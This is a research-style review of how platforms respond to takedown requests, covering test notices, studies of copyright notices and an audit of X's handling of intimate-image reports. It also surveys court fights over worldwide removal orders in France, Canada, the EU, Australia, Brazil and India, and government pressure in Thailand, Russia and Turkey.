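The test probably overstates removals in one way, because Bits of Freedom had decided that the customer would never reply. LaDot, one of the seven, had promised to leave the matter to the police or the courts if the customer claimed to have permission. But many real customers don't reply either. According to EFF, Automattic once reported 44 formal objections to 3,630 copyright notices, or about 1%. Many of those notices were presumably valid, so the users had no grounds to object.

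Surveys give higher figures. In a 2019 study by Jon Penney, 34% of respondents said they would challenge a removal they believed was wrong. In a French government survey published in 2020, 58% of people whose uploads had been blocked said they had contested the most recent block. Both results appear in a list of removal studies at the Stanford Center for Internet and Society.

In *Intermediary Liability in India*, Dara (2011) tested rules that the Indian government had issued that April, under which a company that failed to act on a complaint could lose its safe harbour. Dara sent seven companies frivolous notices with varying features, according to the Centre for Internet and Society, the Indian research group that hosted the project. The demands became increasingly unreasonable. Companies still acted on claims that were clearly invalid in law and removed some content Dara had not complained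 about, according to the Stanford list.

A misreading of the law doesn't easily explain why a company would remove material that nobody complained about. It seems more likely that the company decided deleting too much was cheaper than finding the right item. Dara's design also comes closer than the Dutch one to testing legal specificity, because the notices varied. However, the study came out of a fellowship that the Centre for Internet and Society ran with Google India, and Google stood to benefit from evidence that the rules were too harsh.

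Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec varied the removal system instead of the notice. In their system, a user could pay a deposit to challenge a removal before an independent body. If the challenge succeeded, the user got the deposit back and the platform paid the cost of the challenge. Their results suggest that this would discourage platforms from removing everything and increase the number of correct decisions, as one would expect if platforms over-remove because they lose almost nothing when they remove content by mistake.

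### Real copyright notices

Invented complaints show how companies treat bad notices, but not how common bad notices are. Researchers who study real copyright notices have reached very different estimates:

- Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter examined notices that Google had acted on and found that 31% raised significant questions about whether the copyright claim was valid. More than half of all the notices involved disputes between competitors.
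- The Brennan Center, a US law institute, reviewed 320 copyright and trademark requests and concluded that 47% made weak claims or targeted speech with an important legal defence.
- Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren studied requests to Google that named 9,890 addresses on Israeli websites. About 66% had nothing to do with copyright and concerned somebody's reputation. Among the genuine copyright requests, at least 88% pointed to clear infringement and only 5% to probably lawful uses.

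A single abusive sender produced most of the reputation complaints in the Israeli data, so one person with a grievance can change the overall results. Of the three, the Google notices are the best evidence of over-removal because the company had accepted all of them, but the questionable claims in them were not necessarily false.

Like most of the Dutch providers, some of the services that Urban, Karaganis and Schofield interviewed for their 2016 study removed everything they were asked to. The study also found that large companies increasingly handle copyright with automated tools, while smaller services still process notices by hand. An experiment on one kind of company may therefore predict little about the other.

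Large services do reject some notices. About fifteen years after the US copyright law passed, EFF compared services' transparency reports. Twitter had rejected nearly a quarter of copyright notices, WordPress.com more than a third, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, more than half. All three said the rejected notices were incomplete or abusive.

Daphne Keller, who compiled the Stanford list and used to work on removals at Google, points out that many of these researchers were particularly interested in protecting free expression. Much less research examines the opposite failure, in which a company ignores a complaint it should have acted on.

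### One picture, two ways to report it

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested for this failure on X. They used an AI image generator to make five pictures, each showing a different woman nude from the waist up, and checked with facial recognition software and reverse image searches that none of the women resembled a real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, for a total of 50 posts.

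The researchers reported 25 posts, from five of the accounts, as copyright infringement. They reported the 25 posts from the other accounts as non-consensual nudity, which X's own rules prohibit even when the images are deepfakes. Both groups contained the same five pictures. The researchers sent the reports from accounts in the fictional women's names. In the nudity reports, writing as the woman in the photo, they said that it showed her and that she didn't consent to its publication. In the copyright reports, they said that she owned the photo and added the statements that US copyright law requires.

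| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | None removed |
| Average views per post | 7.4 | 9.1 |
| Action against the five posting accounts | All temporarily suspended | None |

The copyright removals took from about 13 hours to less than 25. X's nudity policy called for immediate and permanent suspension of anyone who originally posts non-consensual nude images, yet the five accounts reported under it received no notification. The University of Michigan repeated the main figures in Hindi (2026), *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, before the study's formal publication that October. Qiwei Li, the lead author, concluded there that legal pressure works and platform goodwill doesn't.

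X's staff probably handled the 25 copyright reports as about five cases, because X removed all the copies of a given picture within minutes of each other. Even with this smaller sample, luck is an unlikely explanation for the results. If X handled ten cases in total, one for each woman and type of report, and the type of report made no difference, the chance that all five removals would be copyright cases is 1 in 252.

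### Why the copyright reports worked

The obvious explanation is the law, because a platform that ignores a valid copyright notice risks being held liable for the infringement. When Li and colleagues ran their test, no federal law required X to remove non-consensual nudity, and section 230 protected it from most lawsuits over users' posts. X had written its own nudity policy and could ignore it with little legal risk.

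But the two kinds of report also differed in other ways. The copyright form required a street address, a link to the original picture and a legal declaration, so the copyright reports were longer and more formal. Different teams may have handled them, and the researchers filed the copyright reports about a week later. These differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 100% to 0%, but the audit compares two whole procedures, and the law is only one part of each.

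Identity checks could matter more. X's nudity form required an official ID, which a fictional woman can't have, so X may have set those reports aside as unverified. X could easily have asked for better proof but did not respond. In an earlier trial, X asked for more information when the researchers sent a short copyright notice.

That trial is the best evidence here on legal specificity, because the fuller copyright notices succeeded where the brief one failed, with the same company, law and kind of content. In another trial, the researchers put a visible watermark on the original picture to make the ownership claim more credible, but it didn't change the speed of removal. X apparently judged notices by whether they were complete, not by how convincing they were. The completed notices came from people who didn't exist, at randomly generated addresses, and claimed copyright in AI-generated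 pictures that US law may not protect. X still removed all 25 posts. The audit is best known for showing that X ignored victims' reports, but it also shows that X accepted false statements, much as the Dutch providers did.

X also left up identical copies of pictures it had just removed. Each woman had reported five copies as nudity and, about a week later, five others as copyright infringement. X removed the five reported for copyright and left up the five reported as nudity. The researchers had already found that reporting one copy did not lead X to remove another, even from the same account.

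The average post in the test had about eight views in three weeks, and no likes or comments, so X had almost no reason to fear bad publicity. This makes the legal difference easier to see, but the result may not apply to images that journalists are writing about. X might have acted quickly on a nudity report about a celebrity, for example.

The audit does not show that X ignores everything outside copyright. *Rights without reach* (2025), by HateAid, a German organisation that supports targets of online abuse, tested reporting under the EU's Digital Services Act. It found high removal rates for illegal content on X, while YouTube's were the lowest and Meta's had fallen. EU law makes hosts liable for illegal content once they know about it, so the result is compatible with Li's view that legal pressure matters. But the two tests covered different content in different countries, so the difference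 in results may not be due to the law.

### Tests since the US removal duty began

Since 19 May 2026, US law has required platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), which enforces the rule. Repeating the audit would now be a good test of the legal explanation. If legal duties drive removals, the same company should remove the same pictures about as often after reports about nudity as after copyright notices.

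Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest is a review of reporting forms in Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, published on the day the duty began. Indicator found a way to report these images on all 16 platforms it checked except Apple's App Store. X had added an option that names the new law. In 2021, *Reporting Revenge Porn*, by De Angeli, Falduti and colleagues, found that only 24 of 45 platforms let people report a specific image or video, and only seven had a dedicated option for such abuse. The 2021 list included niche pornography sites, so the difference between the two reviews doesn't measure progress on the same platforms.

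A reporting form doesn't prove that anyone acts on the reports. X had a form for non-consensual nudity in 2024, and it produced no removals. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026), a walkthrough of platforms' reporting systems, found that companies' inconsistent terms for these images make the right option harder to find. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, November 2026), a study of sexualised images made with X's own AI system, still relied on the 2024 audit for evidence of how X responds to reports.

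Interviews with victims fit the audit's result. The 13 people interviewed for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025) had found reporting "hostile, opaque, and ineffective". Their reports were real, so the interviews avoid the problem of fictional senders. But several of the researchers also worked on the audit, and people with bad experiences may be more willing to take part.

Platforms could supply some of the missing evidence. In May 2026, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged them to include removals under the new law in their transparency reports. Those figures would show how many requests a company receives and grants, but not whether it granted the right ones. A new experiment could measure both wrongly refused and wrongly granted requests by reporting the same AI-generated pictures under copyright, the platform's own policy and the new law, and by sending some defective requests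 as well. Li expects the law to speed up removals but warns that it could also lead platforms to remove lawful content.

### Why government orders are harder to test

All these experiments imitate private complaints. Companies may obey governments more readily because governments can do them more harm, or they may check government requests more carefully because they receive fewer of them. The tests of providers are also old. The Dutch companies were small by today's standards, and the X audit covers one platform over a few weeks in 2024.

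Ethics and law limit what researchers can test. Li and colleagues chose X partly because it has no volunteer moderators, who would have had to look at the pictures, and used new accounts to keep the audience tiny. Testing government requests in the same way would mean forging court orders or impersonating police officers, which is a crime in most countries. Real forgeries provide some rough evidence, but the fake court orders that Google has published are the ones it caught, and they don't show how many others succeeded.

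A government agency could legally run such an experiment with its own genuine requests. NASK, the Polish institute that reports disinformation to platforms, could randomly choose half of its reports to include the relevant law and a full explanation, and send the rest with only a link. Because the choice would be random, any difference in removals would be due to the extra detail. Legal reach is harder to test because nobody can randomly assign market sizes to countries. Instead, authorities in large and small EU countries could report identical posts on the same day, in the same words and under the same EU law, then compare the platform's responses.

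## Court disputes over how far a removal order reaches

A company that fights a removal order in court has to give a judge its reasons for refusing, which transparency reports and test notices seldom reveal. Some companies accept that an order is lawful but deny that it covers users in other countries. Others argue that the official had no power to issue it or that it was too vague to obey. Geoblocking offers a compromise on geographic reach, because the company can obey inside the country and refuse outside it. It is a poor compromise when the company disputes the official's authority, because blocking the content within the country already gives the government most of what it wants.

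### Yahoo and the French auctions

The territorial dispute began in 2000, when a French anti-racist group and a French Jewish students' group sued Yahoo in Paris because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia on its US auction site. France bans displaying such items for sale, while US law allows it. In May a Paris judge ordered Yahoo to make the auctions inaccessible from France. Yahoo replied that French courts had no power over a US website, that the US Constitution protected the listings, and that it couldn't tell which visitors were in France.

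The judge asked three experts to check the last claim. They estimated that Yahoo could recognise about 70% of French visitors from their internet addresses, and nearly 90% if it also asked visitors where they were. In November the judge gave Yahoo three months to comply and set a penalty of 100,000 francs for every day after that.

In January 2001 Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions worldwide, and said the French order was not the reason. It had also asked a Californian court to declare the order unenforceable in the United States. Yahoo won there in 2001, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2006, when the French groups had still not tried to collect any money.

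Yahoo therefore removed worldwide the material that the French judge had wanted hidden only in France. Because Yahoo acted under its own rules, nobody outside the company can tell how much the order influenced the decision. Tumblr's rules-based removals are hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Google in Canada

The Canadian case began when Equustek, a small manufacturer of networking equipment, accused a former distributor, Datalink, of selling a copy of its product. Datalink ignored the Canadian court orders against it, left British Columbia and kept selling online from an unknown location. Equustek then asked Google to help. Google removed 345 individual pages from its Canadian search results, but Datalink moved its sales material to new pages.

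As Conflict of Laws' *Worldwide Removal Order Upheld* explains, Equustek then asked for an order keeping all of Datalink's websites out of Google's results in every country. Google objected that a Canadian court should not control what people elsewhere could find, but acknowledged the change would be fairly easy to make. The courts of British Columbia granted the order, and in 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld it by seven votes to two.

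The majority reasoned that most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so an order limited to Canada would not have stopped the harm. It invited Google to show that obeying would break another country's law. According to the digest in Law Times' *Injunction with worldwide effect was only to way to protect*, Google could ask the court to change the order but had not done so. The two dissenting judges doubted that the order would work and objected that it bound a company that had done nothing wrong.

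Three weeks later Google sued in California to stop Equustek from enforcing the order in the United States. Equustek did not respond, according to IR Global's *Google v. Equustek; Jurisdiction over the global internet*, and Google won in late 2017. The US judge relied on section 230's liability shield. Google took this ruling back to British Columbia, where a judge refused to lift the order in 2018. US law allowed but did not require Google to list Datalink's websites, so Google could obey the Canadian order without breaking US law.

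This reasoning makes a worldwide order easier to defend when the content is unlawful, or at least unprotected, almost everywhere. Few countries give anyone a right to sell a stolen design. Worldwide orders against political insults are much harder to defend, because one country may punish speech that another country's constitution protects.

### Two rulings from the EU's highest court

The EU Court of Justice ruled on both questions within ten days in 2019. *Google v CNIL* arose after CNIL, the French data protection authority, told Google to apply Europe's "right to be forgotten" worldwide. This right lets people ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. Google removed such links from its European sites but left them on google.com. It later offered to hide them on every version of its site from people searching in the country the complaint came from, but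 CNIL considered this insufficient.

CNIL fined Google €100,000 in 2016. Google's parent company had about $75 billion in revenue in 2015, so the fine was less than a minute's revenue, and its size can't explain why Google fought it for four years. Google said it worried that if France could set the rules for every country, other governments could too, and people everywhere would be able to see only what the most restrictive government allowed.

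The court sided with Google, ruling that EU law required delisting across the EU but not worldwide. EU law also required measures that prevented or seriously discouraged Europeans from getting round the delisting. The court added that EU law did not forbid a national authority from ordering worldwide delisting after weighing privacy against free access to information. France's highest administrative court cancelled the fine in 2020, and Google kept its regional approach.

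*Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* concerned a post in which a user called Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, then leader of the Austrian Greens, a corrupt oaf and a traitor. Facebook left the post up when she complained. After a Vienna court ordered its removal, Facebook blocked it only in Austria. She also wanted it removed in other countries, along with copies and posts with much the same meaning.

The Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not prevent a national court from ordering any of this, as long as a worldwide order respected international law. If an order covers posts that repeat the message in other words, it must specify what to look for, such as the person's name and the insult, so that Facebook doesn't have to make its own legal judgement about each post. Legal specificity therefore makes an order easier to obey and also limits how many other posts a court can require a platform to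 find and delete.

The two judgments are compatible, though commentators often contrast them. Both left national authorities room to order worldwide removal without requiring them to do so. EU lawmakers later leaned towards restraint by including a territorial limit in Article 9 of the Digital Services Act.

### X and the Sydney stabbing video

On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a livestreamed service in a Sydney church. Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent X a removal notice for the video, which appeared at 65 web addresses. X hid the posts only from users in Australia. The Independent reported that X was the only platform to disobey the notice and that other companies had removed the video worldwide.

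Australian law required X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the material for Australian users. The commissioner argued that geoblocking was not enough because Australians could still watch the video through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location. X replied that one country's regulator could not decide what the rest of the world saw. It also disputed the notice's validity.

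On 22 April the Federal Court granted a temporary injunction that required X to hide the posts from all users. The commissioner's lawyers soon complained that X had not obeyed it. On 13 May the judge refused to extend the injunction (*eSafety Commissioner v X Corp*, Kennett, 2024).

Justice Geoffrey Kennett accepted that X could remove all 65 links without breaking any law, but did not think this made worldwide removal a reasonable step, according to The Nightly's *Aussie internet cop can't police the global web*. He thought other countries would probably have ignored or disparaged such a notice, and that enforcing it could harm relations between nations. The limits of Australia's power abroad thus became part of the legal argument for reading the order narrowly. The notice identified the posts precisely but left open where X had to remove them.

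Lawyers have read the ruling differently. Human Rights Law Centre's *Powers of Online Safety Act tested in Federal Court case* treats it as deciding that geoblocking is a reasonable step. A&O Shearman's *Australia cannot censor the global internet* stresses that the decision was only interim and did not settle what "all reasonable steps" means. The second reading is safer because there was never a full trial. The commissioner dropped the case on 5 June, according to the case file for the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024).

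X kept geoblocking the video and paid no penalty in this case. The dispute may have helped its reputation with some users. Australian politicians attacked Musk, but two US free speech groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked to join the case to argue against worldwide orders.

### Brazil suspends X

In April 2024, X objected to orders from Brazil's Supreme Court to block certain accounts, disputing both the court's authority and its reasons. According to JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Court fines X over noncompliance with suspension order* (2024), X claimed that the orders broke the constitution and the Marco Civil, Brazil's main internet law. The Marco Civil requires court orders to identify unlawful content clearly and specifically. Blocking a whole account goes further because it also prevents future posts. Musk threatened to restore the accounts, and Justice Alexandre de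 Moraes opened a criminal inquiry into him.

On 7 August Moraes ordered X to block several more profiles within two hours, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Primeira Turma do STF tem unanimidade para suspensão do X no Brasil* (2024). X refused. It has since published a decision from the case by the Supreme Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal), which recounts the police evidence. According to that evidence, a blogger living in the United States had started a campaign to expose federal police officers who worked on Moraes's cases. Others posted photographs of an officer, his wife and his young son, and a senator's post of the officer's picture with the word "wanted" got about 260,000 views.

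The decision weakens the complaint that the court gave no justification, at least for this part of the dispute. X's complaint about secrecy was stronger, since users could not read the reasons until X published them. The company could still argue that the court should have ordered the removal of particular posts and left the accounts alone.

On 17 August X closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. This was a partial form of Hirschman's exit, in which X withdrew the staff whom the court could punish but kept serving Brazilian users. It backfired because Brazilian law requires foreign companies to have a local representative, so the closure gave the court another ground for acting against X.

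Moraes gave X a day to name a representative, and on 30 August he suspended the service across the country. Zanin (2024), one of the judges who reviewed the decision, quotes its conditions, which required X to obey every order in the case, pay its fines and appoint a representative. Moraes also set a daily fine for anyone who used a VPN to reach X. He told Apple and Google to act against VPN apps but withdrew that instruction the same day. His panel of the court unanimously upheld the suspension on 2 September.

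The court also acted against Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company. It froze bank accounts belonging to X and Starlink and took R$18.35 million (about $3.3 million) from them to pay X's fines, as JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024) reports. Starlink at first said it would not block X for its customers, but then did so.

In mid-September X became available again to many Brazilians after it changed the network services that carried its traffic. X said this was inadvertent, and on 19 September the court imposed a new daily fine. By 21 September X had appointed a representative and suspended the accounts, according to Brasil de Fato. *Moraes autoriza X a voltar a operar no Brasil* (A Gazeta do Acre, 2024) gives the number of accounts as nine. Moraes refused X's first request to return because it had not paid everything it owed. X then sent the money to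 the wrong bank, and Brazilians regained access only on 8 October. The fines totaled $5.2 million, according to *Brazil lifts ban on Elon Musk's X* (Sahmkow, 2024).

The timing suggests that losing the market mattered more to X than the fines or the threat of arrest. X held out for 23 days after the August order, when it faced only fines and the threat of arrest, and gave in 22 days after the suspension began. Users were leaving by then, and the rival network Bluesky gained more than two million in the first days of the suspension. The evidence is not conclusive, because the fines also kept growing during the suspension and the court seized the money for them. But X obeyed without having won any ruling on its original objections. Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024) quotes the decision to let X return, in which Moraes wrote that the only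 condition had been full compliance with Brazilian law and court decisions.

### X's challenge to Sahyog

Indian officials send takedown notices to platforms through a website called the Sahyog portal. In 2025, X asked the Karnataka High Court to declare the whole system unlawful, without waiting to be punished over a particular post.

X mainly argued that the government could issue blocking orders only under section 69A, whose safeguards the Supreme Court upheld in 2015 in *Shreya Singhal v Union of India*. In X's view, officials had avoided those safeguards by turning section 79(3)(b), a clause about safe harbour, into a power to order removals. X also argued that the rule behind the notices was unconstitutional because it let individual officers decide what counted as "unlawful".

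The government replied that officers act only against unlawful information, according to *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement* by SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group. That category does not look narrow, because the government's examples included content "showing the Nation in a poor state".

On 24 September 2025 Justice M. Nagaprasanna rejected X's petition on every point. According to a summary by the legal publisher SCC Online, he held that "unlawful" is not vague, because the rule refers to laws already in force, and he noted that the notices cited specific offences. He described the portal as an administrative channel, like a digital post office. He also held that X had to obey Indian law if it wanted to operate in India, and that as a foreign company it could not invoke the free speech rights that the constitution gives to Indian citizens.

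The judge said that only section 69A gives binding power to block content, yet he also said that platforms must obey notices sent under section 79. Such a notice is not formally a blocking order, but the threat of losing safe harbour gives it much the same effect. SFLC.in complains that the judge never properly addressed X's argument that this arrangement evades the safeguards. It also objects to his comparison with the US law on intimate images, which covers one narrow kind of content.

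X appealed, and Business Standard's *X to challenge Karnataka HC order upholding Sahyog portal validity* quotes its complaint that officers could order removals "based solely on allegations of 'illegality'". X told the appeal court that it had complied with 26,641 of the 29,118 requests it received from the Indian government between January and June 2025, or 91.49%, according to South First's *Karnataka HC seeks Union government’s response on X Corp’s petition* (2026). LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC* reports that X offered the figure as proof that it did not intend to defy Indian law.

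Twitter had behaved similarly before Musk bought it. In 2022 it obeyed a batch of Indian blocking orders after the government set a final deadline, then sued over 39 of the web addresses they covered, arguing that the orders lacked proper reasons. The Karnataka High Court dismissed the case in 2023 and ordered the company to pay five million rupees. In both cases the company complied before disputing the government's authority, perhaps because refusing would have put its staff and its access to a huge market at risk.

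On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court of India paused the appeal and three related cases, all of which the government had asked it to take over, in *Union of India & Anr. versus Digipub News India Foundation & Ors* (Supreme Court of India, 2026). According to The Tech Trace's *Edition 34*, which reviewed the government's petition, the government argued that the Karnataka and Bombay high courts had drawn opposite conclusions from *Shreya Singhal*. The newsletter notes that the two courts were ruling on different clauses, one about what users may not post and the other about how platforms must remove it. The pause was still in force on 11 September, when the Bombay High Court postponed two of the cases indefinitely, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*. The 2025 ruling against X stands in the meantime.

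X has also resisted joining the portal. It told the Delhi High Court that it could not be compelled to join (The Wire, *Alleging Censorship, X Tells Delhi HC it 'Cannot be Compelled'*). In February 2026 the court said that safe harbour did not excuse X from joining (Gupta, 2026, *Safe harbour does not exempt X from Sahyog portal*). In August X asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction to join (LiveLaw, 2026, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*). That case concerns deepfakes, which India also regulated through new rules in 2026.

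The Supreme Court may prove sympathetic to the portal. In October 2026 it said it hoped Sahyog would become able to do much more against child abuse material, according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026). That does not settle X's question about who may order the removal of a political post.

### Which objections ended in compliance

| Case | Main objection | Result in court | What the company did |
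|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, France | Geography | Lost in Paris; its US victory did not last | Banned the items worldwide under its own rules |
| Google, Canada | Geography | Lost in Canada; won unopposed in the US | Tried to block enforcement, then to lift the order |
| Google, France | Geography | Won | Kept delisting regional |
| Facebook, Austria | Geography and similar posts | EU court allowed worldwide orders | Had already blocked the post in Austria |
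| X, Australia | Geography | Won at the interim stage | Kept geoblocking |
| X, Brazil | Authority and missing reasons | Suspension upheld | Obeyed after the suspension |
| X, India | Authority and vagueness | Lost; appeal paused | Met 91% of requests while suing |

In four of the five disputes about geographic reach, the company had already removed or hidden some of the content locally before the main ruling. The exception was Yahoo, which claimed that local blocking was impossible. The other four were therefore refusing only the part of a demand that applied abroad, where the government usually had less power to punish them. Some of the orders were very precise, so vagueness can't explain the refusals.

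In Brazil and India, X objected to the demands themselves, lost in court, and mostly complied. This supports legal reach as an explanation, since X obeyed governments that could block it or prosecute its staff, even when it disputed the legal basis. But both cases involve the same company, and the authorities won both. The Australian court ruled for X, so it is unknown whether X would have obeyed a final worldwide order backed by heavy fines.

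Seven cases are also a small and unrepresentative sample. Even X, which sues more readily than most platforms, sued over the Indian system once while it received nearly 5,000 Indian requests a month. Companies choose cases that could set a useful precedent, and a platform has little reason to sue when it can quietly geoblock a post. The court record therefore exaggerates how often companies resist, and how often they resist over worldwide removal. Some disputes leave no public record, and outsiders could read the Brazilian decision only because X published it.

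## Market access, threats and public pressure in country case studies

Most disputes between a government and a platform never reach a judge. Researchers learn about them from interviews, leaks and company statements, which sometimes reveal threats that transparency reports don't count. This evidence is most useful when several companies face the same government at the same time, because they are then subject to roughly the same law and possible punishments.

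### India and Thailand

Sombatpoonsiri and Mahapatra (2024), in *Regulation or Repression?*, compared how the Indian and Thai governments press Facebook, X and YouTube to remove political content. They interviewed 15 unnamed people. In India, they spoke to six platform executives, a digital rights advocate and a journalist whose critical content had been taken down. The seven interviewees in Thailand included two former employees of Facebook and X, and two dissidents who had run pages that those companies took down.

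The study divides government influence into legal, economic and political forms. Legal influence includes vague laws, the threat of losing safe harbour and intimidation of local staff. Economic influence works through taxes, contracts and market access. Political influence works through personal ties with a platform's local executives and through campaigns by the ruling party's supporters. Legal and economic influence are both part of legal reach. Personal ties are harder to express as a loss to the platform, because they mainly affect who in the company hears a request and how sympathetically.

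In 2020 Thailand's digital ministry asked Facebook to block Royalist Marketplace, a group with at least a million followers run by the dissident academic Pavin Chachavalpongpun. The group shared scandalous information about the palace, and Thai law punishes insults to the monarchy with long prison sentences. Facebook let a 15-day deadline pass, then blocked the group in Thailand after the minister threatened to sue. A former employee told researchers that the company had feared police would charge its local team under the royal insult law. Some staff also feared for relatives who worked for the Thai state.

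Facebook gave the government little beyond that. Its staff warned Pavin in advance, which gave him time to open a new group that grew to two million followers. It publicly condemned the demand as a breach of human rights law and said it was planning a legal challenge. Later it threatened to close its Thai office if the government went after the new group as well. This alarmed Thai online businesses, which depend on Facebook, and the government didn't pursue its lawsuits.

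In February 2021, during mass protests by farmers, the Indian government ordered Twitter to take down 1,178 accounts. Twitter took down 500 but refused to remove those of journalists and activists, and accused the government of exceeding its powers. In June the government declared that Twitter had lost its safe harbour because it hadn't appointed a compliance officer. Police also opened a case against the head of its Indian business, whom the company moved to San Francisco. Twitter soon complied with the government's demands.

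Sombatpoonsiri and Mahapatra attribute the difference to three factors:

- how well courts and civil society can check the government;
- how important the platforms consider the country as a market;
- how far the country has its own technology companies or depends on American ones.

All three factors favour the Indian government, so comparing India with Thailand can't show which of them matters. Market size is a plausible explanation, but India has about twenty times as many people as Thailand and earned Facebook only about five times as much money. Facebook made about $209 million from advertising in Thailand in 2020, and its Indian revenue passed $1 billion in 2020–2021. The companies were probably protecting the revenue they expected later, and one former executive called the opportunities for expansion in India "immense".

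The evidence on domestic rivals is weaker. Politicians from India's ruling party promoted a local network, Koo, during the dispute with Twitter. Koo seemed to be closing by July 2024, but X (formerly Twitter) didn't return to its earlier resistance and met most of the Indian government's requests the following year, although it had a new owner by then.

There is more evidence that Thailand depends on American platforms, because the threat to leave worked. Blocking Facebook also hurts a country's own shopkeepers, so a government's threat to block it is less believable. For the same reason, some experts doubted that Thailand would use its tax powers against platforms, even though a military government official had said in 2016 that companies might get tax exemptions for cooperating on removals.

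Twitter was also a key platform for young Thai activists, but as of 2021 it had no registered office or staff in Thailand. It avoided the legal harassment that Facebook faced, which one interviewee attributed to the lack of an office. This is fairly good evidence that a government's legal reach over a platform depends largely on local staff. However, the study doesn't report how often Twitter refused Thai requests, only that it received 178 in the year to June 2021.

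### Four companies in Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its authorities demanded that American companies remove war reporting, opposition material and tools for bypassing its blocks. Platforma's *Big Tech and Russian Wartime Censorship*, a policy paper by the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, describes how four of the companies responded up to 2025.

| Company | Response | What Russia did |
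|---|---|---|
| Meta | Restricted more than 1,700 items in early 2022, then refused wider demands about war coverage | Declared Facebook and Instagram extremist and blocked them |
| X | Complied with relatively few demands | Slowed the service, then effectively blocked it |
| Google | Removed 53% to 61% of the web addresses in 355 requests about search; kept most VPN apps | Slowed and then blocked YouTube in 2024–2025; left the app store open |
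| Apple | Removed news apps, podcasts, music and VPN apps | Left the App Store open; blocked FaceTime in late 2025 |

Roskomsvoboda concludes that complying did not protect companies from being blocked. In its view, Russia blocks a service once Russians have a domestic substitute, whether or not the company has obeyed. Roskomsvoboda campaigns against censorship and wrote the paper to influence EU policy. The conclusion suits its case, because a company would lose nothing by refusing if compliance made no difference to whether Russia blocked it.

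The paper's examples only partly support its claim. Meta and X refused the most and lost access to Russian users, and the paper describes X's loss as a result of its resistance. YouTube, whose owner complied more than half the time, lasted about two years longer than Facebook. Apple complied the most and still runs its store in Russia. This order is roughly what one would expect if compliance did delay the loss of access.

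Russia blocked YouTube even though Google had complied with some of its requests, so partial compliance doesn't guarantee continued access. Compliance may still have delayed the block, since nobody knows when Russia would have acted if Google had refused every request. The existence of domestic substitutes doesn't explain the timing well, because Rutube, a Russian video site, had existed since 2006. The authorities may have waited until they thought Russian sites were good enough, but this is speculation.

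VPN apps, which let people reach blocked websites, are better evidence for Roskomsvoboda's position. Google resisted more than 200 Russian requests to remove them and kept most of the apps, while Apple took down the VPN apps in its store. Both stores stayed open, so Apple could probably have refused at least some of these requests without losing its store. However, Apple's store is normally the only way to install an app on an iPhone, while Android users can get apps elsewhere. Russia therefore gains more from Apple's compliance and may press Apple harder.

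Apple reported removing seven apps from its Russian store at the authorities' request in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 171 in 2024, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple reveals it bowed to Kremlin pressure to remove 190 apps* (2026). Russia's media regulator, Roskomnadzor, relied on the same legal provision for 182 of the 190 removals. The apps removed in 2024 included one that the late opposition leader Alexei Navalny's foundation had made for that year's presidential election.

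The commonly quoted figure of 98 removed VPN apps comes from Apple Censorship's *Unveiling the Extent of VPN App Removals by Apple*. The figure counts every VPN app the project found unavailable in the Russian store, so it may include some that their developers withdrew. www1.ru's *Apple removes dozens of blocking bypass apps from Russian App Store* (2026) reports that Apple hid more than two dozen others in March 2026, while similar apps remained in Google's store.

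In late 2024, Apple explained why it complied with Russian takedown requests. It said that if it broke Russian law, it might no longer be able to run an App Store in the country, and that the US government had encouraged it to stay. The first reason reflects Russia's legal power over Apple's business there. Apple seems to have given the second to limit the damage to its reputation.

Google's behaviour is more puzzling because, like Meta, it suspended advertising services in Russia after the invasion, and so had already given up much of the revenue that the government could threaten. That should have made it refuse more often. Google may have wanted to keep its Russian audience, or to protect people and property still within Russia's reach. Roskomsvoboda's own description suggests a more mundane explanation, that the companies processed Russian demands as ordinary legal requests. If so, Google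 was applying its usual test of whether content broke local law, and a precise request could pass that test because Russia had passed laws that made war reporting illegal.

### Turkey's penalties

Turkey can hurt a platform badly without banning it. Its main internet law, Law 5651, requires large networks to appoint a local representative, answer official requests and publish regular reports. Since amendments in 2020 and 2022, platforms that disobey can face heavy fines, advertising bans and throttling, which slows a service until it barely works. An advertising ban cuts off a platform's income without affecting its users, while throttling drives users away.

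Meta, TikTok, YouTube and X all appointed legal entities in Turkey in 2021. Before the 2023 presidential election, X and Meta admitted that they had blocked content in response to threats of throttling, according to the *Joint Open Letter* (2025) from Human Rights Watch and two other free speech groups. Companies seldom state their reasons so plainly. The government has shown it will carry out such threats. It blocked Instagram for eight days in August 2024, and social networks slowed in Istanbul for 42 hours after police detained the city's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, in March 2025.

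The letter gives these compliance rates from the platforms' reports:

| Platform | Period | Turkish requests met |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | January to June 2024 | 91.8% |
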